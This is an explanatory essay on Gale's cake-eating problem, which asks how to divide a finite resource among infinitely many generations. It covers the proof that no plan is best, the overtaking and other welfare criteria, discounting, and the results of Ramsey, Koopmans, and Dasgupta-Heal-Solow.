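# Gale's cake-eating problem: dividing a finite resource among infinitely many generations

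## What is the cake-eating problem, and where does it come from?

In economic theory, the cake-eating problem is how to divide a fixed stock of something among infinitely many generations. The stock is a cake of size 1 that does not grow or spoil and cannot be replaced. One generation lives in each period, and a planner decides at the outset how much cake each generation gets. The planner wants to maximize total well-being, giving equal weight to every generation's well-being. If each extra bite adds less well-being than the one before, no division is best, because some other division always does better.

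Economists use the cake to represent a resource that does not renew itself, such as oil or a closed groundwater reserve. Philosophers care about the problem because a seemingly modest demand, equal concern for all generations, appears to leave the planner with no right choice.

A *plan* is a list of nonnegative shares c1, c2, c3, ... that together do not exceed the cake. One plan gives the first generation half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Another gives the first generation everything, and a third leaves the whole cake uneaten forever. A generation that eats a share c gets well-being u(c), where the *utility function* u is the same for everyone. Utility rises with c, but each equal increase in c adds less than the one before, a property called *strict concavity*. The standard example here is u(c) = √c. A share of 0.01 gives a utility of 0.1 and a share of 0.04 gives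 0.2, so four times the cake brings only twice the well-being. The endless list of utilities a plan produces is its *utility stream*. For the halving plan, the stream is 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on, which adds up to about 2.41.

Strict concavity is what makes it worth spreading the cake around. Suppose two generations have shares of 0.36 and 0.04. Their utilities are 0.6 and 0.2, or 0.8 together. Give each of them the average, 0.2, and the pair gets about 0.89 from the same amount of cake. With u(c) = c this gain disappears: every plan that uses up the cake has a total of exactly 1, they all tie for best, and there is no puzzle. (Fair cake-cutting, where a few people with different tastes want to divide a cake so that nobody feels cheated, is a different problem.)

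### When the line stops

If there are finitely many generations, say N, the best plan gives each 1/N of the cake. The average of the N utilities cannot exceed the utility of the average share, because u is concave, and the average share cannot exceed 1/N. Total utility is therefore at most N × u(1/N), which is √N when u is the square root. Equal division reaches this maximum, and no other plan does because u is strictly concave.

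If four generations divide the cake equally, each gets a quarter and a utility of 0.5, for a total utility of 2. With a hundred generations, each gets a hundredth and the total is 10. With 10,000 generations, each gets a share of 0.0001 and a utility of 0.01, but the total rises to 100. The total has no upper limit as the number of generations grows, and dividing the cake among a million generations would bring it to 1,000.

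As N grows, these equal plans approach the worst plan for the endless line, even though their limit is the natural guess for the best one. The seventh generation, for example, gets 1/7 of the cake when the line has seven members and 1/100 when it has a hundred, and its share keeps shrinking towards zero. The same holds for every other generation, so in the limit everyone gets nothing and the whole cake is left uneaten. That plan has a total of 0, while any plan that gives some generation a positive amount has a positive total.

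Failing to find an optimal plan does not prove that none exists. The proof requires a separate argument, which takes an arbitrary plan for infinitely many generations and improves it. But the finite case already shows why a planner cannot solve the problem for a very long finite horizon and assume that the answer carries over to an infinite one.

### From Hotelling's mines to Gale's cake

The worry behind the cake-eating problem is older than the problem itself. Hotelling (1931), in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources*, wrote about mines and oil wells at a time when American conservationists were calling for slower extraction. He remarked that it might seem that extraction "can never be too slow for the public good". Whatever rate anyone proposed, he wrote, someone would point to the eventual exhaustion and "urge more delay".

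Hotelling did not pursue this thought. He assumed that an optimum rate exists and argued that monopolists, who hold back output to keep prices up, tend to produce more slowly than that. In his own calculations he discounted future value at the rate of interest, which prevents the difficulty from arising. He did recognize the general danger, writing that problems of this kind are "peculiarly liable to become entangled with the infinite".

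The cake-eating problem goes back to David Gale, a mathematician at Brown and then Berkeley whom most economists know for the Gale–Shapley algorithm for stable matching. In *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, Mitra and Sorger (2014) cite Gale's 1967 paper "On Optimal Development in a Multi-Sector Economy" (*Review of Economic Studies*) for the cake-eating model and for the finding that a single planner who does not discount the future has no optimal plan.

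Gale's 1967 paper mainly aimed to prove that an optimal path exists, and Majumdar and Peleg (1992), in *A Note on Optimal Development in a Multi-sector Nonconvex Economy*, describe this proof as his main result. The sutdy of such paths goes back to Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save if it adds up well-being over an infinite future without discounting. Khalifa and Hurcan (2011) describe the work that followed. Samuelson and Solow extended the problem to many capital goods in 1956, and Atsumi and von Weizsäcker proposed a way to compare plans whose totals may be infinite in 1965. Gale in 1967 and William Brock in 1970 used that method to show that an optimal path exists. Gale first had to study balanced growth, the long-run behaviour of "good" programmes, and the prices that go with an optimal one. Sobel (2009), in *ReGale*, explains that an optimal programme has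 roughly two phases: the economy builds up its stock until it is near the best steady state it can sustain, and then stays close to it. Sobel also warns that optimal programmes need not exist, and that the limit of optimal programmes for finite horizons need not be optimal.

Gale told the cake story in his own words a year later, in a survey for mathematicians, *A mathematical theory of optimal economic development* (1968), which the journal *Matematika* carried in Russian in 1970 as *Математическая теория оптимального экономического развития*. We start with one unit of cake, and each day we must decide how much to eat and how much to keep. (He has days where the ethical literature has generations; the mathematics is the same. He also allows any concave utility function, where the argument needs a strictly concave one, as the tie under u(c) = c shows.)

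Gale's survey first shows that in his model, once utility is measured from the level of the best steady state, no plan's total can rise above a certain bound. He still has to show that some plan attains the highest possible total, and the cake example shows that this does not follow from the bound. The utility function u(c) = c/(1 + c) illustrates this more clearly than the square root, whose totals have no bound. Equal division among N generations then gives a total of N/(N + 1), which is 0.8 for four generations, 0.99 for a hundred and 0.9999 for ten thousand. The totals approach 1, but no plan reaches it, because every share eaten yields less utility than its own size.

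An earlier example in the same survey also has no optimal plan, but for a different reason. Let u(c) = c, and let whatever the planner sets aside double by the next period. Anything eaten today could have been twice as much tomorrow, so the planner should always wait, and a planner who always waits never eats. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, describe the same predicament as that of a miser who grows "fabulously rich while living in abject poverty". In that example, the reason to delay is growth. The cake doesn't grow, so the only reason to delay eating it is the gain from spreading it more thinly. This makes the cake problem more disturbing, since we can't blame it on an unrealistic rate of return.

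Gale explains why the cake-eating problem does not contradict his own existence theorem. In his general model, utility depends on all of the economy's activities, and the theorem requires it to be strictly concave in them jointly. The cake economy has two activities, eating and storing. Utility is strictly concave in eating but does not change with the amount stored, so the theorem does not apply. If the planner also valued stored cake, and the resulting utility function were strictly concave in both activities, an optimal plan would exist.

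Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016) write in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* that economists have known since Gale's 1967 paper that an optimal plan may not exist when the "golden rule", the best stock to hold forever, is not unique. The cake is an extreme case of this. Its stock stays constant only if nothing is eaten, which is possible with a whole cake, half a cake or no cake at all. All of these steady states are equally good, so the economy has no single target to settle towards.

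Uniqueness was not enough either. According to Fabbri and colleagues, Brock showed in 1970 that with a unique golden rule a plan exists that is best in a weaker sense, but Bezalel Peleg pointed out in 1973 that one of Brock's examples has no plan that is best in the stronger sense. Gale's paper needed only a small repair, a 1971 *Correction* that restored some missing absolute-value signs in the proof of one theorem after a reader, D. Nachane, noticed that the argument did not work as printed.

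The problem has a single planner, and that matters. Mitra and Sorger study the case where several players eat from the same cake and each cares only about their own consumption. With three identical players, square-root utility and no discounting, their conditions give an equilibrium in which each player takes a quarter of the remaining cake in every period. No player can gain by changing their plan alone, because the others would eat most of any cake that player saved. But an equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a best plan. If all three agreed to take a tenth instead of a quarter, each would nearly double their total utility, and a twentieth would be better still. Once the players act together, they face the planner's problem again.

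### Two things called discounting

Mitra and Sorger's statement that the lone planner has no optimum applies to a planner who does not discount. Economists use "discounting" for two different practices. One is *pure time preference*, which means giving well-being less weight only because it comes later. The other is giving extra *consumption* in the future less weight because people may be richer then and so benefit less from it. A planner can do the second while giving everyone's well-being equal weight.

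The Ramsey rule puts the two together:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which an extra unit of consumption loses value as its date moves further into the future, δ is the rate of pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption. η is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by one per cent. For u(c) = √c, η is ½. The rule is named after Ramsey, but Beard and Kaczmarek point out that the formula does not appear in his 1928 paper.

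If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, δ is 1 per cent and η = ½, the discount rate is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 per cent. At that rate, compounded continuously, an extra unit of consumption a century from now counts for about 0.14 of a unit today. If δ is zero instead, the rate falls to 1 per cent and the future unit counts for 0.37. Everyone's well-being then has equal weight, and the future unit counts for less than one only because people a century from now would be consuming about 7.4 times as much and would benefit less from a little more.

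The second kind of discounting does not help the cake planner, because shares that have to fit inside one cake cannot keep growing. While the shares stay equal, g is zero. If they shrink, g is negative, and an extra bite does more good later than now. The utility function already accounts for all of this. That leaves δ, which models with separate periods usually express as a *discount factor* β, the weight of the next generation's utility relative to this one's. Since β = 1/(1 + δ), a δ of 1 per cent per period makes β about 0.99, and β = 1 means no pure time preference.

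Writers on discounting have often confused pure time preference with other reasons for discounting. Hotelling considered the objection that future pleasures are ethically equivalent to present ones of the same intensity. He answered that capital is productive, that remote pleasures are uncertain, and that his sums measured the value of goods produced, not happiness. None of these replies justifies pure time preference, and the first does not apply to the cake, which produces nothing while it is stored.

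Uncertainty is a more serious reason for discounting, and applied work often includes it in δ without making this explicit. Beard and Kaczmarek note that the δ of 0.1 per cent a year in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics consists entirely of an assumed risk of human extinction. A planner who uses this δ allows for the chance that a generation will never live, but can still care about it fully if it does. The cake problem, however, assumes that the generations are certain to continue forever, so a β below 1 can only mean that a generation counts for less because it comes later, which Ramsey thought indefensible.

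## Why is no plan best when all generations count equally?

When β equals 1, each generation's well-being counts the same, wherever it is in the line. Moving cake from one generation to another is then worthwhile whenever the receiver gains more than the giver loses. The proof that no plan is best combines this fact with the finite size of the cake.

Suppose someone proposes a plan as the best one. If it gives two generations different shares, a and b, the planner can make an *equalising transfer*, replacing both shares with their average m = (a + b)/2. This uses the same amount of cake and leaves everyone else's share alone. The pair's combined utility changes by

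g = 2u(m) − u(a) − u(b)

which is positive because u is strictly concave. In the halving plan, for example, the first two generations get 0.5 and 0.25. Giving each of them 0.375 raises their combined utility from 1.207 to 1.225, so g is about 0.018. A best plan therefore cannot contain two different shares.

That leaves the plans that give every generation the same share c. If c is a millionth of the cake, the cake runs out after a million generations, and it eventually runs out for any other positive c too. It lasts forever only if c = 0, but any plan that feeds anyone is better than feeding no one.

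Gale proves the result in a couple of lines by averaging the shares of two neighbouring generations. His argument does not cover the plan in which nobody eats, since neighbouring generations all get equal shares, but that plan is easy to rule out.

### Comparing plans whose totals are infinite

A transfer "raises the total" only if the totals can be compared, and with square-root utility they can't always be. Suppose generation t receives 0.608/t² of the cake, so that the shares add up to one cake. The utilities are then 0.78/t, and their running total grows without limit, though so slowly that it passes 10 only after about 209,000 generations. Equalising the first two shares gains 0.063, but the total is infinite both before and after, so the plain sums don't differ. Throwing away half the cake and dividing the rest in the same proportions also gives an infinite total, although every generation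 is worse off. If plans were ranked by plain sums, all of these would tie for best.

Economists instead compare running totals. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, credit this approach to Atsumi and von Weizsäcker in 1965, Gale in 1967 and Brock in 1970, among others. For a plan c and a rival c′, let D(T) be the lead of c after T generations:

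D(T) = [u(c1) + … + u(cT)] − [u(c′1) + … + u(c′T)]

The plan c is *overtaking-optimal* if, for every rival,

lim inf D(T) ≥ 0 as T → ∞

and it is *maximal*, or weakly overtaking-optimal, if, for every rival,

lim sup D(T) ≥ 0 as T → ∞

Fabbri and colleagues give the same definitions with integrals in place of sums. The lim inf is the lowest value that D(T) keeps returning to, or close to, however large T gets, and the lim sup is the highest such value. They differ when D(T) keeps moving between separate values. Take the utility streams 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first is one unit behind after every odd generation and tied after every even one. Its lead D(T) has a lim inf of −1 and a lim sup of 0, so if we compare only these two streams, the first is maximal but not overtaking-optimal.

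The original criteria, as described in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018), also differ in how they treat a gap between plans that shrinks to zero. Von Weizsäcker's version requires a plan's running total of utility to be at least as high as its rival's at every date from some point on. Gale's version uses the lim inf of the difference between the totals, so it ignores such a gap. Suppose u(c) = c, and compare eating the whole cake at once with the halving plan. After T periods, the running totals are 1 and 1 − 1/2^T. Eating everything at once is strictly better under von Weizsäcker's version, because the halving plan is always slightly behind. The two plans tie under Gale's version, which seems right because both add up to 1.

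No cake plan is maximal, so none is overtaking-optimal. After an equalising transfer between two generations, the old plan is behind the new one by exactly g from the later generation onwards. The lim sup of the old plan's lead is therefore −g, which is below zero, so the old plan is not maximal. The plan in which nobody eats is not maximal either, since any plan that gives some generation a share c is ahead of it by at least u(c) from that generation on.

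### Why the weaker test works for growing economies

In Brock's growth models, the weaker test restores a solution if the golden rule is unique. For an economy with one good, where a stock x becomes f(x) by the next period, *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* defines the *golden rule* as the stock that maximizes f(x) − x, the amount people can eat while keeping the stock constant. For stored cake, f(x) = x, so f(x) − x is always zero and every stock is a golden rule.

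In his existence proof, Gale attaches prices to the goods and looks for a plan that is *competitive*, meaning that at every date no other choice of activities would give a higher sum of utility and profit at those prices. He then compares it with a rival plan. The rival's lead in total utility at date T equals the value of the extra stock the competitive plan still holds, minus the losses the rival has built up by making worse choices at those prices. In the economies his theorem covers, every plan worth considering approaches the same golden rule, so the difference in stocks approaches zero and only the rival's losses remain.

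With a cake, the difference in stocks need not fade, because one planner may finish the cake while another keeps half of it forever. Suppose that u(c) = c/(1 + c) and the price of cake is 1 at every date. The utility of eating a share c never exceeds its price, and storing cake brings neither profit nor loss, so eating nothing is a competitive choice at every date. This plan therefore meets all the conditions for optimality in Gale's theorem except strict concavity in both eating and storing. Yet it is the worst plan of all, because every other plan eats some of the cake that this one stores forever.

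The growth models that fail the stronger test do so for a different reason. Fabbri and colleagues construct an economy with two capital goods and one consumption good, in which the golden rule is unique and allows consumption of 2/9. Near it, the capital stocks can circle forever while consumption swings above and below 2/9, so one plan's lead over another can rise and fall without settling. No overtaking-optimal plan exists from stocks near the golden rule, but a maximal plan exists because the economy can reach the golden rule in finite time from any positive stocks. The weaker test allows a lead that keeps switching between plans, whereas an equalising transfer of cake produces a constant lead.

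### Infinite value is not the cause

No plan is best even when every plan's total utility is finite. With u(c) = c/(1 + c), as we saw, totals come as close to 1 as we like, but no plan reaches 1. D(T) then converges to the difference between the two plans' totals, so both tests amount to choosing the larger total, and there is no largest total.

The curvature of the utility function matters, since with u(c) = c every plan that uses up the cake ties for best. Linear utility can produce ties even when dates have different weights. Lahiri (2025), in *A Deterministic and Linear Model of Dynamic Optimization*, proves that these linear problems always have a solution if the weights have a finite sum, but the solution need not be unique.

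The result depends specifically on how utility curves at very small shares. Suppose utility rises in a straight line up to a share of one tenth and bends only after that. Then any plan that uses the whole cake and gives nobody more than a tenth is best, since no plan can get more utility per unit of cake than the straight part provides. Without a straight stretch at the start, thinner slices always yield a little more utility per unit of cake, so the planner can improve any plan by slicing the cake more thinly.

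### Other ways of ranking the future

The two steps of the proof do not depend on adding up utilities. No cake plan is best under any ranking that satisfies *strong Pareto*, so that an outcome is better if some generation gains and none loses, and that counts every equalising transfer as an improvement. Strong Pareto eliminates the plan in which nobody eats, and equalising transfers eliminate all the others. The ranking may leave some pairs of plans unranked and need not be transitive, since a single comparison is enough to eliminate each plan.

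The condition about transfers follows from more basic ones. Jonsson and Voorneveld note that any ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and additivity must compare two streams by total utility whenever they differ in only finitely many places. *Finite anonymity* means that it does not matter which of two generations gets a given utility, and *additivity* means that adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison does not change how they rank. Under finite anonymity, the streams 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, … are equally good. By additivity, they remain equally good when we add any other stream to both, so shifting a unit of utility between two generations never makes a stream better or worse. After an equalising transfer, we can therefore shift utility within the pair until one generation is back at its old level and the other is g above its own. By strong Pareto, this is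 better than the original stream, so the transfer was an improvement.

A planner who gives extra weight to the worse off has the same problem. Such a planner adds up a concave function of utility instead of utility itself, which makes equalising transfers more attractive. The problem can therefore arise even when u(c) = c, because the function being added up is still concave in consumption.

*Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys the many criteria that economists and philosophers have proposed for infinite populations, including those based on overtaking, averages, hyperreal numbers and the position of the worst off. The criteria below come from the literature, and what each implies for the cake follows from its definition in a few lines.

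**Maximin** ranks outcomes by the well-being of the worst off. In any cake plan, at most a hundred generations can have more than a hundredth of the cake, and a similar limit applies to every smaller fraction. Shares must therefore fall towards zero, so the lowest level of well-being (strictly, the limit that the lowest levels approach) is zero in every plan. All plans tie for best, even the one in which nobody eats, and this tie violates strong Pareto. **Leximin** refines maximin by breaking ties according to the next worst off. When two plans differ in only two shares, it favours the plan in which the smaller of those two shares is larger. Equalising transfers then count as improvements, and again no plan is best.

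The **long-run average** also makes all plans tie. By the bound for finitely many generations, the total utility of the first T generations is at most √T, so their average is at most 1/√T. This is 0.1 for a hundred generations and 0.01 for ten thousand, and it tends to zero. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, defends this criterion and knowingly gives up strong Pareto for it. He requires only that an outcome be better when every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. This weaker principle never applies to a choice between cake plans, because utilities shrink towards zero in every plan. The average therefore gives the planner no reason to prefer any plan to one in which nobody eats.

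Under **limit-discounted utilitarianism**, which Jonsson and Voorneveld propose, one stream is at least as good as another if the lim inf of their discounted difference is not negative as the discount factor β rises towards 1. Suppose the first two generations have shares of 0.36 and 0.04, and the planner gives each 0.2 instead. The first loses 0.153 in utility and the second gains 0.247, so the transfer is worthwhile if β is above 0.618. If the poorer generation is number 101 instead of number 2, β must exceed 0.995. For any fixed β below 1, some such transfers are not worthwhile, and a best plan exists. But every such transfer becomes worthwhile once β is close enough to 1, so in the limit there is no best plan.

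This criterion also has the odd consequence that the planner can give the first thousand generations nothing, start the same plan after them, and the outcome is exactly as good. This follows from what Jonsson and Voorneveld call the Compensation Principle, which says that we can postpone a stream by one generation without loss if the new first generation receives the stream's long-run average. For a cake plan, that average is zero.

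All these comparisons of running totals and discounted sums put the generations in order of time, and Goodman and Lederman object that a truly impartial ranking should not depend on such an order. They study a ranking in which one outcome is at least as good as another if the differences in utility add up to zero or more, or to plus infinity, *regardless of the order in which we add them*. The cake problem still has no best plan under this ranking. An equalising transfer changes only two generations' utilities, and those two changes have the same sum in any order, so the transfer is still an improvement.

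### Giving infinite totals exact values

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) instead gives infinite totals precise values using the *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal can be written as an endless sequence of real numbers, and two sequences that agree from some point on represent the same hyperreal. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω, and 1, √2, √3, … represents its square root, √ω. The value of a utility stream is the hyperreal that its running totals represent. If every generation has a utility of 1, the stream has the value ω, and if every generation has 2, it has the value 2ω.

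Under any cake plan, the running total after T generations is at most √T, which it reaches only if the first T generations share the whole cake equally. After enough generations, the remaining cake has some arbitrarily small size r, and the next T generations can get at most √(rT) from it. No plan is therefore worth even a thousandth of √ω. The plan with shares of 0.608/t², for example, is worth roughly 0.78 times the natural logarithm of ω, which is infinite but far smaller than √ω. Equalising its first two shares adds 0.063 to that value, whereas an ordinary sum would be infinite before and after the change. Since every plan with unequal shares can be improved in this way, none has the highest value.

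Ord's method also shows that no plan would be best even if the ranking had no gaps. If a plan's running totals keep crossing those of a rival, the sequences alone may not determine which hyperreal is larger. Mathematicians settle all such cases with an *ultrafilter*, a consistent rule for deciding which sets of dates count. They need the axiom of choice to show that one exists, and no one can write one down in full. Ord points out that the verdicts on which all ultrafilters agree are exactly those of the overtaking criterion, which leaves some pairs unranked. Fixing a single ultrafilter ranks every pair of plans, but there is still no best plan, because an equalising transfer adds g to a plan's value under every ultrafilter.

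## What restores a best plan, and at what cost?

The proof that no plan is best assumes that all generations count equally, that the cake cannot grow and has no substitute, that even the thinnest slice is worth eating, and that one planner controls everything. Economists have changed each of these assumptions. Some of the changes restore a best plan, but they usually leave someone worse off.

### Giving later generations less weight

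Suppose the planner discounts, with β below 1, and so maximizes

√c1 + β√c2 + β²√c3 + …

Let one generation have a share s and the next a share s′. Moving a small amount of cake from the first to the second lowers the first's utility by 1/(2√s) per unit of cake and raises the second's, after discounting, by β/(2√s′). In a best plan these must be equal, since otherwise a small transfer in one direction would improve the plan. So √s′ = β√s, and each share is β² times the one before. The shares add up to c1/(1 − β²), where c1 is the first generation's share, and since they must use up the cake, c1 = 1 − β².

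The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confirms that this plan is best. For any plan,

√c1 + β√c2 + β²√c3 + … ≤ √(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) × √(c1 + c2 + c3 + …) ≤ 1/√(1 − β²)

and only the plan just described reaches the upper bound.

With β = 0.99, the first generation eats 1.99 per cent of the cake, and the generation 100 places later eats about 13 per cent as much. The first 35 generations together eat half the cake. The halving plan is also the best plan when β is about 0.71.

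Discounting restores a best plan because it limits what the far future can contribute. If the planner saved the whole cake for generation 1,001 onwards, the best division among them would be worth 0.0003 at β = 0.99, compared with 7.09 for the best plan that starts now. At some point, therefore, spreading the cake more thinly over remote generations stops being worthwhile.

As β approaches 1, however, every generation's share goes to zero. The first generation gets 0.2 per cent of the cake for β = 0.999 and 0.02 per cent for β = 0.9999, and no later generation gets more. The best plans therefore approach the plan in which nobody eats, as equal division does when the number of generations grows.

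### Ramsey's bliss and Koopmans's experiments

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. He also worked out the discounted case, but insisted on a constant rate. If people discounted the next fifty years at a higher rate than later years, he pointed out, those alive in 1928 would compare 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while those alive in 2000 would use the higher one. Each generation would then want to revise its predecessors' plan. The discounted cake plan avoids this because every generation eats the same fraction, 1 − β², of what is left.

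For his main result, Ramsey needed a way to handle infinite totals without discounting. He assumed that the economy can reach, or at least approach, a highest level of well-being, which he called *bliss*. He then minimized the total shortfall from bliss. This total is infinite for a plan that never approaches bliss, but finite for plans that approach it fast enough, so the planner can compare those plans by their totals.

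It follows that the amount saved per year, times the marginal utility of consumption, should equal the gap between bliss and current well-being. Ramsey credits Keynes with an argument for this rule. If a nation saves z pounds a year and spends one of them instead, it delays its approach to bliss by 1/z of a year. The delay reduces total well-being by 1/z times the current yearly gap, and at the best rate of saving this loss equals the benefit of spending the extra pound. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300, which he admits is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

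Ramsey's method does not help the cake planner. A nation can build up capital by saving a little each year, but a cake cannot grow, so the shares must shrink towards zero. If u(c) = c/(1 + c), which has a ceiling of 1, every sufficiently late generation falls short of the ceiling by almost 1, so the total shortfall is infinite under every plan.

In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), Tjalling Koopmans considered the problem of optimal growth too unfamiliar for anyone to choose an ethical principle before seeing its consequences. He therefore ran "logical experiments", applying different principles to a simple growing economy to see what plan each would lead to.

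The population in Koopmans's model grows forever. He found that if the planner adds up the *average* well-being of each period, zero is the lowest discount rate for which a best path exists. To count every *person* equally, the planner must give more weight to the averages of later periods, because those periods contain more people. This amounts to a negative discount rate, so no best path exists.

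We can see why from plans that keep capital and consumption per head constant. If capital per head is above the golden rule level, people can consume the excess and still consume more at every later date. If it is at or below that level, savings earn at least the rate of population growth, so a loaf that someone gives up today becomes more than a loaf later, for a person no better fed than the one who gave it up. Either way, the plan can't be best.

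Koopmans concluded that an endless future may place "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He granted that Ramsey, using artificial assumptions, had found a fair solution for a population of constant size, so he blamed endless population growth and not infinity alone. Gale's cake problem is harder than the case Koopmans considered, because giving every generation equal weight leaves no best plan even when all generations are the same size.

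### A resource that grows, or that capital can replace

Suppose that uneaten cake grows by 1 per cent per period. Every generation can then eat 0.99 per cent of the original cake forever. But if utility is the square root of consumption and every generation's utility counts equally, there is still no best plan. Moving cake to later generations raises total utility until each generation eats about 2 per cent more than the one before, and a cake that grows by 1 per cent cannot sustain that forever.

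A best plan exists for this growing cake if utility is more sharply curved, with η constant and above 1. Utility then has a ceiling, and consumption grows fast enough to make the total shortfall from that ceiling finite, as in Ramsey's model. With u(c) = −1/c, for example, η is 2, and the best plan gives the first generation about half a per cent of the cake and raises consumption by half a per cent per period.

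Oil does not grow in the ground, but a society can invest in machines that reduce its need for oil. Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal and Robert Solow analysed this possibility in 1974. In their model an economy uses capital, labour and an exhaustible resource to produce output, which people can either eat or invest. Without capital or without the resource, it produces nothing. A common version, with constant population, no technical progress and capital that does not wear out, is

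Y = k^a × q^b

where Y is yearly output, k is capital and q is the amount of the resource used in a year. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output depends on each, and their sum is below 1.

This economy can sustain constant consumption forever if a is greater than b. It can do this by keeping output constant and investing the fraction b of it every year. Capital, k, then grows steadily, and the resource needed each year falls in proportion to k^(−a/b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, doubling the capital cuts the resource needed to an eighth. Yearly use falls fast enough that the total over all time is finite, and a low enough output keeps that total within the economy's stock.

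A planner who discounts at a constant rate will not choose such a path. Asheim and Mitra (2008) explain in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth* that any discount factor below 1 forces consumption towards zero in this model, even when constant or rising consumption is possible. The return on capital falls towards zero as the resource runs down. By the Ramsey rule, consumption grows only while that return exceeds the discount rate δ, so it must eventually decline. Setting δ at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent only postpones the decline. I find this the most awkward result for anyone who discounts in order to make the sums finite, because discounting, rather than the technology, impoverishes distant generations here.

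Equal weight can give a best plan here, one in which consumption rises forever. For a constant η, this requires that a exceed b and that

η > (1 − b)/(a − b)

which comes to 4.5 for exponents of 0.3 and 0.1. The square root, with an η of ½, falls far short. Without discounting, a best plan must make an extra unit of the resource equally valuable in every year, so resource use must stay proportional to Y/c^η. Consumption rises as long as capital earns a positive return, and output has to keep up with it. If η is ½, Y/√c does not dwindle, and the plan would need an infinite stock of the resource.

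### How much depends on the utility function

Critics also object that equal weight demands too much saving from early, poorer generations. Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, reply that a more curved utility function can reduce this saving without discounting. In their example, two generations share two units, and each unit that the first leaves uneaten becomes four for the second. With square-root utility and equal weights, the first generation gets 0.4 and the second gets 6.4. If the second generation's utility counts only half, they get 1 and 4. Equal weights with logarithmic utility, which is more curved, give the same result.

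They prove a general version for three kinds of economy, including the Dasgupta–Heal–Solow one. For any path on which consumption never falls and no generation can gain without another losing, some utility function makes that path the unique best one when all generations have equal weight. The proof finds falling prices at which no other feasible path is worth more. It then builds a utility function, segment by segment, whose slope between one period's consumption and the next lies between the two periods' prices. Compared with the original path, any other path then loses at least as much utility as it saves in cost at those prices.

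Asheim and Buchholz acknowledge a drawback of this flexibility, which is that equal weight by itself does little to narrow the choice. To make a constant path best, for instance, they need a utility function that stops rising at that path's level of consumption, and a second function to break ties. Someone who thinks we discover the shape of well-being rather than choose it cannot adjust it to get a palatable answer.

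The result also does not extend to the cake. It requires an economy in which postponed consumption grows and every generation can have the same positive amount without waste. Stored cake does not grow, and infinitely many generations can have equal shares only if nobody eats any.

Asheim and Mitra instead propose "sustainable" discounting. Their planner discounts as usual when the present generation is worse off than the future, but ignores the present generation's interests when it is better off. In the Dasgupta–Heal–Solow model, this allows consumption to grow while capital is productive, then protects later generations from the decline that ordinary discounting would cause. With a cake, all plans tie, because a plan's value can never exceed the discounted average of well-being from any later date on, and that average goes to zero as the date moves later.

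### When life needs a minimum

So far the number of people in each generation has been fixed. A planner who can choose that number can divide the resource into ever thinner slices within a single period, by adding people instead of generations. Dasgupta and Mitra found in 1982 that when the planner also chooses the population in an economy with an exhaustible resource, equal weight again yields no optimum.

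In *Proof for a Case Where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, however, Koopmans (1974) studied a population of constant size that needs at least m units of the resource per unit of time to survive. When the resource runs out, everyone dies. A cake of size 1 can therefore keep people alive until time 1/m at the latest, and only if they never eat more than the minimum.

The planner chooses both the rate of consumption c(t) and the end date T so as to maximize

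∫ e^(−δt) v(c(t)) dt, from t = 0 to T

where v(c) is well-being at consumption c. Koopmans assumes that v is zero at the minimum m and strictly concave above it, and that it rises infinitely steeply at m, an assumption that only simplifies the proof. His theorem states that exactly one best path exists for every δ of zero or more. When δ is zero, consumption stays at a constant level ĉ, which satisfies

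v(ĉ) = ĉ × v′(ĉ)

until the cake runs out at time 1/ĉ. When δ is positive, consumption starts higher and falls according to

e^(−δt) v′(c(t)) = e^(−δT) v′(ĉ)

reaching the same level ĉ at the moment the cake runs out.

The condition for ĉ means that ĉ is the consumption level with the most well-being per unit of cake, v(c)/c. In the original problem, smaller slices always raise this ratio. Here, each generation must use part of its share just to stay alive, so cutting slices below a certain size lowers the ratio.

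If v(c) = √(c − m) and the minimum consumption m is a thousandth of the cake per period, the best consumption level without discounting is 2m, and life lasts 500 periods, half the longest possible time. Discounting "advances the doomsday". At a discount rate δ of 0.1 per cent per period, life ends after about 396 periods. At 1 per cent, it ends after about 145, and the first people consume about 19 times the minimum.

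With equal weight, this model does have a best plan, but that plan ends human life earlier than necessary. This is because the model sets well-being at bare survival to zero, so extra people living at the minimum add nothing. Koopmans notes that some such zero point is necessary whenever population size is open to choice. If bare survival were worth something, the best plan would spread the cake over a longer time at lower consumption.

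### Several eaters, one cake

A lone planner who does not discount never wants to finish the cake quickly. But in Mitra and Sorger's game, where each player is a dynasty that lives forever, three players who also do not discount and have square-root utility each take a quarter of what is left in every period.

To see where the quarter comes from, suppose that two of the players always take a fraction A of what is left. If the third leaves a unit of cake uneaten, only 1 − 2A of it survives the others' next helping. The third player therefore balances a unit of consumption now against 1 − 2A units next period. By the same reasoning as in the discounted plan, its consumption should shrink by the factor (1 − 2A)² each period. If it too takes the fraction A, the cake shrinks by the factor 1 − 3A. In equilibrium these factors are equal:

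1 − 3A = (1 − 2A)²

The positive solution is A = ¼, so the cake shrinks to a quarter of its size each time.

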